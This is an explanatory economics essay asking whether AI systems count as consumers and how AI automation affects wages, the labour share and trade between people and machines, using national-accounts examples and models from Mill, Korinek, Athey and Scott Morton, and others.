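# Whether AI systems act as consumers, and what that means for human incomes

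## How spending becomes income

People have asked for about two hundred years who would buy the goods, and what people would live on, if machines did most of the work. The economist David Ricardo first welcomed the machines of the Industrial Revolution because they would make goods cheap, but later feared they would leave workers without jobs, as the economist Alex Imas recalled in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Machines took over most of the jobs Ricardo had in mind, and people found others. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question in a broader form because it can do office work and research and, with robots, a growing part of manual work.

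A worker earns pay and spends it, and that spending becomes someone else's income. An AI system can do the same job, but it has no rent to pay or children to feed. Whether that causes problems, and for whom, depends on how money moves between firms and households.

### A small economy

Economists call this movement the circular flow. One party's spending is another party's income, which that party then spends or saves. The idea goes back to the physiocrats, eighteenth-century French economists who compared money in an economy to blood in a body, according to CORE Econ's *Aggregate demand and the multiplier model*. Spending becomes income because every transaction has two sides. In an example from Macmillan's *Measuring the Value of Economic Activity*, Jack paints Jill's house for $10,000, and that $10,000 is both Jill's spending and Jack's income.

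With more than two people the money takes a longer route. McCulla and Smith (2015), in *Measuring the Economy*, an introduction to the US national accounts, imagine an economy that makes only bread. A farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $3, and the baker sells bread to a consumer for $7. The table below multiplies their prices by a hundred and adds an invented split between pay for work and pay for property. (In their version everyone earns by labour alone.)

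| Firm | Sales | Paid to another producer | Wages | Rent and profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | $100 | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Mill | $300 | $100 | $120 | $80 |
| Bakery | $700 | $300 | $240 | $160 |
| Total | $1,100 | $400 | $420 | $280 |

Suppose customers spend $700 at a bakery. The bakery pays $300 to a mill for flour and $240 to its workers, and the remaining $160 goes to the landlord as rent and the owner as profit. These amounts always add up to what customers spent, because profit is whatever remains after the other payments. The mill divides its $300 in the same way, as does the farm that supplies its grain, until all $700 has become somebody's wages, rent or profit.

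Adding up the three firms' sales gives $1,100, but counts the wheat three times and the flour twice. Statisticians therefore leave out intermediate purchases, the things a producer buys and uses up in making something else. They count only final demand, the purchases of end users. In this example, final demand is $700 of bread, which equals the $700 of wages, rent and profit.

Counting wages along the whole supply chain also gives a better idea of how much human work goes into a product. The bakery's own wages are 34% of its sales, but wages along the whole chain come to 60%. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI who joined Imas in the interview with Patel, made this adjustment for American computers and electronics. He found that owners of capital receive about half of what buyers pay, and the rest goes to people working somewhere in the supply chain.

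Now suppose the baker replaces the whole staff with machines that, unrealistically, cost nothing to buy or run. If the bread still sells for $700, then $240 moves from wages to profit. Total income is still $700, but total wages fall from $420 to $180. The spending still becomes someone's income, but that doesn't determine who receives it or whether that person will buy the bread.

Income can also leave the loop. A McGraw Hill textbook lists three leakages: saving, taxes (less subsidies) and imports. If the households in the table save $100 and spend $600, $100 worth of bread goes unsold unless someone else spends in their place, which often happens. Macmillan's *The Circular-Flow Diagram, Revisited and Expanded* traces household savings through the financial markets into investment. If the mill borrows the $100 and pays people to build a new millstone, total spending returns to $700, with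 $100 of it going to the millstone instead of bread. Taxes return to the loop when governments buy things, and exports bring in money from abroad.

### The spending identity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. National accountants sort the spending on it into four parts:

Y = C + I + G + NX

- Y is GDP.
- C is consumption, the goods and services that households buy. It includes housing, even the rent that homeowners in effect pay to themselves.
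- I is investment: the buildings, equipment, software and research that firms will use for more than a year, plus new homes and any change in inventories, the stocks of goods that firms hold. Buying shares does not count, because a share is a claim on things that already exist.
- G is government purchases, such as teachers' work, roads and defence. A state pension is not part of G, since the government gets no good or service in return. The money enters C when the pensioner spends it.
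- NX is net exports, meaning exports minus imports. Accountants subtract imports because C, I and G already include them.

Households are by far the largest buyers. In McCulla and Smith's figures for the United States in 2012, household consumption made up 68.4% of GDP, investment 15.5% and government purchases 19.6%, while net exports subtracted 3.5%.

Accountants can also add up incomes, which gives gross domestic income (GDI). The two totals are equal in principle but differ slightly because they come from different data. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put inflation-adjusted growth at an annual rate of 4.3% measured by spending and 4.4% measured by income.

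The equation holds even when goods go unsold. When a carmaker builds a car and fails to sell it, the accountants add the car to inventories. It enters I as though the carmaker had bought its own product, and Y still equals the sum on the right. The equality of spending and income therefore doesn't show that output must find buyers. Sales depend on aggregate demand, the total that buyers plan to spend on final output over a period, and that can fall short of what firms have made. Firms with unsold stock then produce less. According to CORE Econ, output often falls in recessions because people are buying less.

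### Four ways to have an income

A person can get money to live on by selling work, by owning property, by receiving transfers or by selling off assets.

Work is the main source of income for most people. Americans received $13.9 trillion in personal income in 2012, according to the accounts that McCulla and Smith reproduce. Employees' pay, including benefits such as employers' pension contributions, accounted for $8.6 trillion. Property brought in $2.1 trillion in interest and dividends and $0.5 trillion in rental income. Another $2.4 trillion came from transfers, such as state pensions and unemployment benefit, for which the recipient supplies nothing in return at the time. Owners of unincorporated businesses, such as self-employed plumbers and family farmers, received $1.2 trillion, which combines pay for their work with a return on their tools and land. These amounts add up to more than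 the total because the accounts then subtract contributions to social insurance.

That list does not include selling assets. The accounts exclude gains from rising share or house prices because a change in an asset's price is not income from production. A person can still live for years by selling shares, but the cash comes from the buyer, the sale produces nothing new, and the seller owns less afterwards. Someone with $300,000 of shares who sells $30,000 worth a year runs out after ten years if the shares earn nothing.

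Owners of a profitable company do not always receive cash from it, either. American corporations made about $1,550 billion after tax in 2012, paid out $859 billion as dividends and kept $691 billion. Any gain to shareholders from the profits the companies kept came through the share price, and to spend it they had to sell shares or borrow against them.

People then divide their income between spending, tax and saving. The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is the share of an extra unit of income that a person spends on consumption. McCulla and Smith describe an imaginary person who earns 100, consumes 50, pays 20 in tax and saves 30. If a raise of 10 led this person to consume 6 more, the MPC would be 0.6, even though they consumed only half of their original income. The MPC is more useful than the average for working out how consumption changes when money moves from one person to another.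 If $100 moves from a worker with an MPC of 0.9 to a shareholder with an MPC of 0.4, their combined consumption drops by $50. Total spending need not drop as much, since the money the shareholder saves may pay for somebody's investment. Much of the disagreement about whether machines that spend nothing would leave goods unsold is about whether the extra saving would pay for investment in this way.

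### The labour share

The labour share is the part of national income paid for human work. The rest goes to owners of capital, land and other property. In the bread economy, the labour share is 60% before the bakery automates and 26% afterwards. The usual rough figure for rich countries is also 60%, and Patel says the share has been about that high for many hundreds of years. Economists call its steadiness a Kaldor fact, after Nicholas Kaldor, who listed it as a regularity of economic growth. Imas is surprised that the share stayed so high through the automation since the Industrial Revolution.

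The latest American figures are lower. Workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026). Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, puts the share at 65% in the early 1950s. It was still 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026), so nearly all of the decline has come in this century.

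A second measure divides employees' pay by gross domestic income. It was 49.6% in the same quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which it averages less than half, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

The two numbers differ partly because they treat the income of the self-employed differently. If a plumber working alone takes in $100,000 after expenses, some of it pays for the plumber's time and some is a return on the van and the tools, but no record separates the two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector, according to the technical notes to its *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Preliminary* (2026). If those employees earn $30 an hour and the plumber works 2,000 hours, the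 bureau would count $60,000 of the plumber's income as labour income, while the second measure would count none. The bureau's measure also leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households, and covers about 76% of GDP.

These choices can change the result by 8 to 10 percentage points, close to the 11-point decline in the bureau's measure since 2000. In the 2012 accounts, employees' pay was 52.7% of gross domestic income, which matches the bureau's latest figure only by coincidence. Counting all the income of unincorporated businesses as labour income raises the share to 60.3%. If the question is what people have available to spend, it makes sense to subtract the wear and tear on buildings and machines from the total. Doing so, without counting unincorporated business income as labour income, gives 62.3%.

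Some economists doubt that labor's share of income has fallen at all. In the interview with Patel, Imas pointed to research in which the decline disappears when the accounting rules are held constant. For example, accountants used to treat software and research as a cost of production and now treat them as investment, which raises measured output and profit but not wages. This change probably explains part of the long decline. It cannot explain the recent part, because the 2012 accounts already followed the new rule, and employees' pay has since fallen from 52.7% to 49.6% of gross domestic income.

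Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If the bread economy doubled its output to $1,400 while the labour share fell from 60% to 40%, wages would rise from $420 to $560. A milder version of this happened in the United States in the year to the third quarter of 2026, when workers gained less than owners did. Hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation while output per hour rose 2.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

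### Three separate questions

The question "Who will buy the goods, and what will people live on?" combines three issues: whether firms find buyers for their output, whether anyone pays for human work, and whether people have income. Any one of these can go well while another goes badly.

When a car goes unsold, the people who built it have still been paid. The assembly workers have received their wages, and may have spent them, by the time the carmaker discovers that nobody wants the model. Production without sales cannot continue for long, but many recessions begin this way.

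Strong sales and record profits can also coexist with stagnant pay. Batten (2026), in *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged*, observed that American firms' inventories shrank in the second quarter of 2026 for the fifth quarter in a row, which is very unusual outside a recession. Buyers were taking goods faster than firms restocked them. Corporate profits had risen 22.8% in a year. Over the same year, hourly pay in nonfarm business fell 0.1% after inflation, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary count, and the labour share reached what was then its lowest recorded level. These figures do not establish that AI was the cause.

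A retired teacher has an income without being paid for work. Her state pension comes from taxes on what other people earn and buy, and any dividends she receives come from company profits. If machines produced everything those companies sold, both payments could continue, as long as the companies found customers and she kept her legal claim to the money. In the same economy, a forty-year-old who loses a job when a bakery automates, and who has no pension or shares, would receive none of the total income.

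## What buying by foreigners does for domestic income, and how far AI resembles a foreign country

Suppose the households in the bread economy start spending $100 of their $700 on imported coffee. The bakery then sells only $600 of bread, and wages, rent and profit along the chain from farm to bakery fall by $100. If the coffee growers spend that $100 on bread, sales and incomes return to $700, and the households still have their coffee. Exports support incomes at home in this way, as foreigners spend what they earned from their own sales.

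AI has no household to feed, so it resembles a trading partner that sells to people but buys nothing from them in return. Whether that makes people poorer depends partly on how trade works between partners with very different abilities and needs. Economists have studied that question since Ricardo.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Ten people live in a village, and each works ten hours a day. In an hour a person can make 1 unit of food or provide 1 unit of care, such as nursing. With their 100 hours, the villagers produce 60 food and 40 care a day. Across the river an operator, either a person or a firm, runs machines for 20 hours a day. In an hour the machines can produce 10 food or 2 care, so they are faster than a person at both. The operator has been producing 150 food and 10 care a day.

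Both sides can still gain from trade because they give up different amounts of food to provide care. A villager gives up 1 unit of food to provide a unit of care. A machine provides the same care in half an hour, in which it could have made 5 units of food. Because the villagers give up less food for each unit of care, they have a comparative advantage in care, even though the machines provide it faster. Both sides gain if the machines give the villagers between 1 and 5 units of food for each unit of care.

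At a price of 3 food per unit of care, the operator stops making care and buys 10 units from the village for 30 food. The machines now make 200 food, so the operator has 170 left after paying the village, 20 more than before. The villagers spend 50 hours on care and 50 on food, sell 10 care, and end the day with 40 care and 80 food, which is also 20 more food than before.

The price is the village's terms of trade, or how much it receives for each unit it sells. At a price of 1.2, the villagers would gain 2 food a day and the operator 38, while at a price of 5 the villagers would gain all 40. Comparative advantage sets these two limits but doesn't determine where the price will settle between them. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes the same point about human workers and AI.

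### How demand sets the price

The English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, worked out what determines the rate at which two countries exchange goods. In his example, making 10 yards of cloth takes as much labour as making 15 yards of linen in England and 20 yards in Germany. The English therefore trade cloth for German linen, at a rate between 15 and 20 yards of linen for every 10 yards of cloth.

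Mill begins with a trial rate of 17 yards of linen for 10 yards of cloth. In his example, the Germans want 10,000 yards of cloth at this rate, but the English want only 13,600 yards of linen, which trades for 8,000 yards of cloth. The Germans, short of cloth, offer 18 yards of linen instead. At that rate the English take 16,200 yards of linen, and the Germans cut their order to 9,000 yards of cloth. Those amounts are equal in value at 18, so the rate stays there. Economists call this reciprocal demand, meaning that the price depends on how much each side wants of what the other sells.

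Mill then supposes that the Germans want a fixed amount of cloth and would not take a yard more at any price. If the English want more linen than that cloth will buy, they can only bid against one another, and the rate can fall almost to 15, where England gains nothing. The Germans would stop a little short of 15 to keep English linen-makers from returning to the business. Mill concluded that "the market is cheapest to those whose demand is small."

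This rule is bad for the village. Because the villagers always want more food, an operator who wants only 10 units of care will pay a price close to 1. The villagers do better if they have several things to sell. In Mill's example, the English get better terms once they can offer iron as well as cloth, because they no longer have to get the Germans to take more and more cloth.

Trade with people also has to save more than it costs to arrange. Mill observed that the cost of carrying goods can use up the whole saving from trade, in which case each country makes the goods itself. If the operator had to spend 4 food arranging and checking each unit of human care, it would pay the villager at most 1 food, and the trade would be pointless.

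### When the other side has no use for care

The example so far assumes that the operator wants care. The table reruns it for operators who don't, with the original bargain for comparison.

| What the operator accepts for food | Village's food per day | Village's care per day | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 care, at 3 food each | 80 | 40 | Both sides |
| Nothing the village has | 60 | 40 | Nobody |
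| Power from a stream, for 30 food | 90, or 80 if its owner hires carers | 40, or 50 if she does | The operator, the stream's owner and anyone she hires |
| IOUs, for 30 food | 90 at first | 40 | Villagers now, at a cost to villagers later |

An operator who wants nothing from the village has no reason to sell to it. The operator could give food away, and the villagers would be better off without giving anything in return. Selling them the food and never spending the money would have much the same effect, though the villagers would have to issue new money to replace it, or their own trade might suffer. Mill presumed that using money instead of barter does not change the law that governs international values.

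Few operators could keep selling without spending what they earn, because machines use power and wear out, and the suppliers of power and parts expect payment. Eventually the operator will spend the proceeds, turn them into claims on property or stop selling, unless someone is willing to cover its costs indefinitely.

Very cheap food can still hurt a villager who lived by growing food for her neighbours. She loses her customers, and the neighbours keep the savings. In a podcast, the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, described American trade with China in a similar way. Americans got cheaper toys, shoes and electronics, and some firms got cheaper equipment, while the American businesses that made those things suffered (EIG, 2026).

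Next, suppose the operator needs power and nothing else, and one villager owns the only stream. She receives 30 food a day. If she keeps all of it, the other nine gain nothing. If she spends 20 of it on 10 units of care from her neighbours, they earn 20 food in ten hours that would otherwise have made 10. Mill noticed a similar roundabout effect. A third country that buys English cloth, but makes nothing the English want, can pay with what it earns from selling to the Germans, and England's terms improve all the same. So an operator with no use for care can still raise the pay of carers, as long as someone along the line wants care. (If the operator wanted the fields instead of the stream, it would also compete with villagers who need them to grow food.)

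Income from land or power is not safe either. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, modelled a country that lives by exporting natural resources. Richer countries combine the resources, N, with skilled labour, L, to make the world's output:

Y = L^γ × N^(1−γ)

In competitive markets, the exporting country receives a share 1−γ of world output. A technology that saves on resources raises γ. If γ rose from 0.7 to 0.8, the exporting country's share would fall from 30% to 20%, and it would be poorer unless world output grew by more than half.

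Finally, the operator might sell on credit. Suppose it sends 30 food a day in exchange for IOUs at 4% interest. After a year it holds claims to 10,950 food, which earn 1.2 food a day in interest, and it can collect that interest by sending that much less. If it goes on lending 30 food a day, the interest will equal the whole shipment after 25 years. The village will then be back at 60 food, with a debt of about 274,000 food. Villagers could pay with property instead. If they had sold the stream, they would have eaten well for a time, but the operator would never again have to pay anyone for power.

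Lenders usually get nervous before 25 years have passed. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) includes this in its model of a Latin American economy that imports AI, where the country pays a higher interest rate the more it owes abroad.

### Gains from trade and a living wage

People often cite comparative advantage as a reason why machines cannot make human work worthless. In *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, an interview for the American Enterprise Institute, James Pethokoukis (2022) asked Korinek, of the University of Virginia, why machines and people wouldn't gain from trading with each other, as rich and poor countries do. Korinek replied that the theory concerns parties who "value each other's products". Even then, it does not imply that the terms of trade will be good enough for both to make a living.

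Both parts of the answer are true in the village. If the operator doesn't want care, no trade takes place. If the operator does want it, the villagers get at least 1 unit of food for an hour's work, because they could produce that much themselves. But this minimum protects only people who have a field. A carer without one has to accept what customers will pay, and the theory doesn't guarantee that this will be enough to eat.

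The minimum is also a poor guide to how people's pay will change over time. Suppose the machines improve at care, so that a machine-hour now makes either 8 units of care or, as before, 10 food. Machine care now costs 1.25 food a unit instead of 5, and nobody will pay a person more than that. The village had been getting 30 food for its 10 care and now gets at most 12.5, so its total drops from 80 food a day to at most 62.5. The villagers still do better than the 60 they would have without trade, as the theory implies, but they are much poorer than they were the day before. If they let their fields go wild while care paid well, they might not even be able to get back to 60.

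Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* accepts that wages rose during two centuries of automation, but argues that a technology able to replace people in every kind of work may break the pattern. *On comparative advantage and AGI* uses the example of horses, which people still keep for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. It adds that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them. The opposing essay, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, replies that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI and can specialise and trade with it, which horses could not do. It also expects people to own the AI and to spend the gains on human work. When asked, though, its author agrees that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee such work would pay enough to eat. The two sides still disagree about how well AI can replace people and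 what its owners will buy, and the theory of trade doesn't settle either question.

A whole country can be in the village's position. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that developing countries compete in the world economy mainly with abundant labour and natural resources, and that AI is likely to reduce the need for both. A government can in principle tax the winners in its own country to compensate the losers, but no institution exists to do this when the winners and losers live in different countries.

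Estimates for the next decade are less gloomy. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) used a model of world trade to project how much AI will add to annual growth in income per person in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the G20. In their central scenario, it adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country. Countries that are slow to adopt AI still gain from cheaper imports, though they become less competitive as exporters. But the model assumes that AI doesn't change the share of people in work, so it can't show what would happen to incomes if AI put many people out of work.

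### AI as an import from a monopolist

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) take the comparison with foreign trade literally by modeling a small country that buys AI from a single foreign supplier.

The country has two sectors, A and B, and in the main version neither exports anything. Sector A employs skilled and unskilled people. Sector B consists of many firms with slightly different products. New firms can enter by paying a fixed domestic licence fee, which households get back as income. The AI supplier charges sector B firms an access fee for using AI and a usage fee for each unit they produce. A firm either adopts AI or doesn't, and one that does needs no unskilled workers. Those workers move to sector A, where each additional worker adds less output than the one before, so their wages fall.

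The country's income is then

Y = w_S L_S + w_U L_U + F N

where w_S and w_U are the wages of skilled and unskilled workers, L_S and L_U are their numbers, F is the licence fee and N is the number of firms in sector B. Payments for AI do not appear because they go abroad.

A monopolist selling AI will try to charge almost as much as the AI saves. Suppose a product used to take $8 of unskilled work, and the supplier charges $7.90 to replace that work. The firm saves 10 cents and customers barely notice, while $7.90 that a local worker used to earn leaves the country. But as more firms adopt AI, the wages of displaced workers fall, and the supplier has to keep its fees low enough that no firm rehires them.

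Displaced workers can lose twice, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". Take an unskilled worker whose pay falls from $20 an hour to $17 when cheap AI arrives, while prices fall by 5%. Her pay now buys what $17.89 used to buy. The supplier then raises its fees and prices return to their old level. She might hope that dearer AI would get her old job back, as a tariff on a competing import might. But a small rise in the fee doesn't make firms give up AI. Her wage may go up a little, say to $17.20, because sector B shrinks and releases skilled people into sector A, where they make unskilled work more valuable. She is still worse off than when AI was cheap. (The dollar figures are invented.)

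This result holds only if households spend a fair amount on sector B's products, since otherwise the higher prices would not matter much. Skilled and unskilled people must also be able to replace each other fairly easily in sector A. Where they can't, the unskilled may be partly protected or may even gain from higher fees. In this model, the country as a whole loses from high fees but generally gains from cheap AI, even though cheap AI lowers the real pay of unskilled workers.

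Montes-Rojas and colleagues simulated a 1% fall in the world price of AI and found that the effect depends on whether AI replaces workers in formal jobs. If it does, demand for those workers weakens and the informal sector absorbs more people. If AI instead makes formal workers more useful, formal employment, wages and output all rise.

The assumption of a monopoly may also be wrong. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), the structure of AI markets poses significant risks to competition, but the makers of large language models do seem to face some competition, and their prices have fallen. If prices keep falling, more of the saving will reach the firms and customers who use AI, though this would not help displaced workers find other work.

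The main model has another gap, which matters more for the question of who buys what. Firms' sales have to cover AI fees as well as wages and licence fees, but households are the only buyers, and their only income is wages and licence fees. The country would need another source of money to pay the AI supplier, such as exports, foreign loans or property sales, and the main model includes none of these. Athey and Scott Morton's simpler benchmark does include exports. In that benchmark, both goods trade at fixed world prices, and cheaper AI always raises national income, although one group of workers loses. Sending money abroad does not by itself make a country poorer.

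Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, put the missing payment in. His country has exporters, local services that can use foreign AI agents, and a third kind of work that only people can do. It pays for the agents by exporting. If it doesn't borrow, total spending is

E = (1 − μ_T) Y_T / (γ_T + γ_N μ_N)

where Y_T is the output of goods that can be traded, γ_T and γ_N are the shares of spending that go to those goods and to local services, and μ_T and μ_N are the shares of each sector's revenue that go to foreign agents.

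Suppose tradable output is 400 and people spend 40% of their money on tradable goods and 40% on local services. With no agents, total spending is 400 / 0.4 = 1,000. If foreign agents then take 10% of the revenue of local services, another 4% of spending goes abroad, and total spending falls to 400 / 0.44 = 909. To get back to 1,000, the country must raise its tradable output by 10%, to 440. So when an accounting firm with only local customers pays for foreign agents, other firms' exports have to cover those payments.

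In Levy Yeyati's model, wages can fall only until people would rather not work. Above that floor, displaced workers find other jobs at lower pay. At the floor, they stop working, and further use of foreign agents in local services always lowers the country's income if suppliers' costs stay the same. Real output can fall too if the supplier keeps enough of the saving. Using accounts for Brazil, Levy Yeyati found that a share of about 0.15 is enough. If a task costs $10 when a person does it and almost nothing when an agent does, that share means a price of $1.50. For exporters the share is 0.66, or a price of $6.60, because they can use agents to produce more and sell it abroad.

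These thresholds are illustrations, since Levy Yeyati had no data on how many tasks agents have taken over or how suppliers and buyers split the saving. In his model, consumption can also rise while income falls, because cheaper agents make local services cheaper.

### Where AI stops resembling a country

Foreign competition has mostly affected things that people can ship or send. A Chinese factory could replace an American shoe factory but not a local accountant. The accounting firm in Levy Yeyati's example can buy the accountant's work from AI and keep all its local customers. AI can therefore compete for many jobs that distance used to protect.

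A country also can't double its workforce in a year, while an AI company can run as many copies of a system as it has chips and electricity for. This weakens a premise of the argument from comparative advantage, that machine time is scarce. The operator would pay up to 5 food for a unit of care because a machine would need half an hour to provide it, and could make 5 food in that time instead. An operator with plenty of idle machines, and all the food it can use or sell, gives up nothing by having a machine provide the care. It then has no reason to hire a villager, unless it prefers care from a person. Econlib describes the same danger, that if wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to copy a worker's skills, they fall as computing gets cheaper.

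When a shoe factory opens abroad, its workers and their households spend the wages on food, phones and perhaps an American film. An AI system that does the same amount of work doesn't add these consumers. Part of what customers pay for its work covers electricity and chips, and the rest goes to the companies involved and the people who finance them.

The largest difference between AI and the foreign country in the models is that AI has owners who consume and who may live in the same country as the workers it displaces. If the supplier that charges $7.90 belongs to people in the same town, the money stays in the country, and national income does not fall as it does in Athey and Scott Morton's model. But the worker who used to earn $8 benefits only if the owners spend some of that money on something she can sell. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that their model may be a useful approximation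 even for a country that makes its own AI, if the profits do not circulate widely there. People can also own shares in foreign AI companies. A Brazilian pension fund that holds stock in an American AI company gets back part of what Brazilian firms pay for the company's agents, and the fund's pensioners can spend that money in Brazil.

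## What makes something a consumer

A pensioner who spends a dividend on groceries is a consumer because the groceries are for the pensioner's own use. The accounting firm whose fees helped pay that dividend also buys things, such as electricity, coffee and the work of AI agents, but it is not a consumer because it buys them to provide services to its clients. If AI systems can only buy things as the firm does, all their purchases ultimately depend on what some person wants. An AI system that could buy things to satisfy its own wants would be a new kind of consumer.

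### How statisticians define consumption

Most countries compile their national accounts by an international standard, the System of National Accounts (SNA), whose newest edition dates from 2025. *Use of income accounts*, the UN Statistics Division's draft of the SNA chapter on consumption, defines a consumption good or service as one used to satisfy people's needs or wants directly, rather than to produce something else. The user must be a household, a government, the central bank or a nonprofit institution that serves households.

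A bakery's flour is therefore an intermediate purchase and its oven an investment. The same flour would be consumption if a household bought it to bake at home, so the classification doesn't depend on the goods themselves.

Under these rules, no company except the central bank is a consumer. Companies may buy the same food and electricity as households, but accountants record those purchases as either intermediate inputs or pay in kind. If a software company gives its staff free lunches, the lunches count as part of the employees' pay and as the employees' consumption. Any income a company does not pay out counts as saving.

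This definition excludes AI companies, and the AI systems that work inside them, because it restricts who can be counted as a consumer. We therefore can't use it to judge whether an AI system could ever do what consumers do.

The accounts also record who pays separately from who benefits. When a government buys $1,000 of hospital treatment for a patient, statisticians record $1,000 of spending by the government and, in a parallel account, $1,000 of consumption by the patient's household. Total consumption is the same in both accounts.

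### Three tests

Three questions bring out what the pensioner does and the accounting firm does not:

- Whose wants decide the purchase?
- Whose income pays for it?
- Does the purchase serve a further product?

A consumer in the full sense buys what it wants with its own income and doesn't use the purchase to make something for sale. A butler who chooses his employer's wine is not the consumer, because he is spending the employer's money to suit the employer's taste. A hospital patient is a harder case, because the treatment serves the patient's needs but taxpayers pay for it.

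Asking who could cancel a purchase and keep the money often makes it easier to tell whose wants decide it. If a butler cancels an order he placed for his employer, the employer keeps the money, so the employer's wants decide the purchase.

A baker's breakfast keeps the baker alive and able to bake, so in a sense it helps make a further product, bread. Accountants still call it consumption, because they treat satisfying people's wants as the purpose of the economy. Electricity keeps a server running in much the same way, but they call that an intermediate purchase.

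### People and machines on the same terms

Korinek (2018) asked in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* what economics would look like without this special treatment of people. He set out how standard models describe people and machines, then described both in the same way.

| | People, in standard models | Machines, in standard models | Either, in Korinek's description |
|---|---|---|---|
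| What they take in | Consumption | Investment | Resources that maintain, improve or multiply them |
| What they supply | Labour | Capital services | Services used in production |
| What describes their behaviour | Preferences | Technology | A rule that works like preferences |
| How their numbers change | A law of population growth | A law of accumulation | A growth function |

Korinek's word for taking in resources is absorption. People and machines together absorb everything the economy produces:

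X^h + X^m = Y = F(A^h L^h, A^m L^m, T)

X^h is what people absorb and X^m is what machines absorb. Output, Y, depends on the work that people and machines supply (L^h and L^m), on how productive each kind of work is (A^h and A^m), and on a resource in fixed supply such as land or energy (T).

How much each machine absorbs determines how many machines there will be. Suppose a server needs $3,000 a year for power, repairs and eventual replacement. A fleet of 1,000 servers that absorbs $3 million a year stays at 1,000. If it absorbs $3.3 million, and the extra $300,000 buys servers at $3,000 each, it grows to 1,100. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), Korinek noted that economists can use the same mathematics to describe such behaviour as maximising either satisfaction or growth.

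The usual labels of consumption and investment depend heavily on taking the human point of view. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output, of which people use 70 and machines use 30. The standard description is that people consume 70 and invest 30 in machines that will serve them later. The same quantities also fit the reverse description, in which machines consume 30 and the other 70 is an investment in the people who maintain them.

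For the same reason, the quantities don't show who owns what. Korinek considers an economy in which machines absorb just enough to keep their numbers steady, while people absorb the product of their own work and all the income from land. This could describe an economy in which people own the machines, or one in which the machines are, in his phrase, "emancipated but broke". The quantities also don't show whose wants direct the economy, since, as Korinek points out, absorbing resources doesn't require consciousness. Nor do they show whether anyone earns a wage from the 30 that goes to machines, which could pay engineers or go to an automated factory.

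The labels do affect GDP. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of a report on AI and economic growth, Korinek noted that a server farm enters GDP as a capital good, but most of what an AI system uses day to day, such as energy and maintenance, counts as intermediate. A person's heating bill, by contrast, counts as consumption. He therefore thought it quite possible for AI to advance very quickly while GDP barely grew, or even fell if AI made energy more expensive for people.

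He illustrated this with two islands, where humans on one sell oil to AIs on the other and buy services in return. The AIs' technology doubles every year. The humans love the services but spend only a small part of their income on them. GDP measured on the human island therefore rises modestly, while GDP measured on the AI island would almost double each year.

Korinek doesn't discuss how putting the AIs on their own island changes the way sales are classified. Oil shipped to the island is an export, which counts as final demand, while the same oil sold to a power station supplying a domestic data centre is an intermediate purchase. The oil workers could earn the same in both cases, so whether a sale counts as final demand is a poor guide to whether people earn income from it.

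### What economists mean by an AI agent

Economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that firms use in production, according to Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*. By an AI agent they mean a system that can take a general instruction, form a complex plan and carry it out on its own, including by making deals with others. One instruction they cite is to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent with that task might buy stock, advertising and delivery. (The Darden School of Business uses a looser definition in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an account of Korinek's work, where an agent need only act autonomously, sense its surroundings, affect them and have a goal.)

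In economics, "agent" can mean anyone in a model who pursues their own aims, such as a household, or someone who acts for another person, such as an estate agent. The retail agent acts for someone else, because the person who instructed it put up the $100,000 and will own whatever it makes with the money.

Whether AI agents also have aims of their own is less clear. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models made choices as consistent as those of the people in economics textbooks. They still think it would be a mistake to keep existing economic models and simply replace "household" with "AI". Other research has cast doubt on whether language models' preferences are stable, and developers can't be sure what goal their training has produced. Small differences from human behaviour may also grow when many agents deal with one another. Hadfield and Koh wrote about the language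 models of 2025 and warned that the findings might not hold for later ones.

Even perfectly consistent choices would not make an agent a consumer. A good butler also chooses consistently.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the three tests to six purchases, or near-purchases, by AI systems and the companies that run them.

| Case | Whose wants decide | Whose income pays | Serves a further product? | Final demand |
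|---|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre buys electricity | Its customers' | Its customers' or investors' | Yes | Passes on its customers' demand |
| An agent orders a family's groceries | The family's | The family's | No | Passes on the family's demand |
| An agent pays a person to run an errand | The client's | The client's | Only if the client is a business | Passes on the client's demand |
| An AI-run company reinvests all its profit | The shareholders', if they could stop it | The shareholders' | Yes | Adds investment |
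| An AI spends its own money on something it wants | The AI's | The AI's | No | Adds a new consumer |
| A space probe copies itself | The owner's at launch, then perhaps nobody's | The owner's at launch | Yes, more probes | Adds investment at launch |

Only the AI with its own money would be a new consumer. The reinvesting company and the probe's owner add to final demand without consuming anything.

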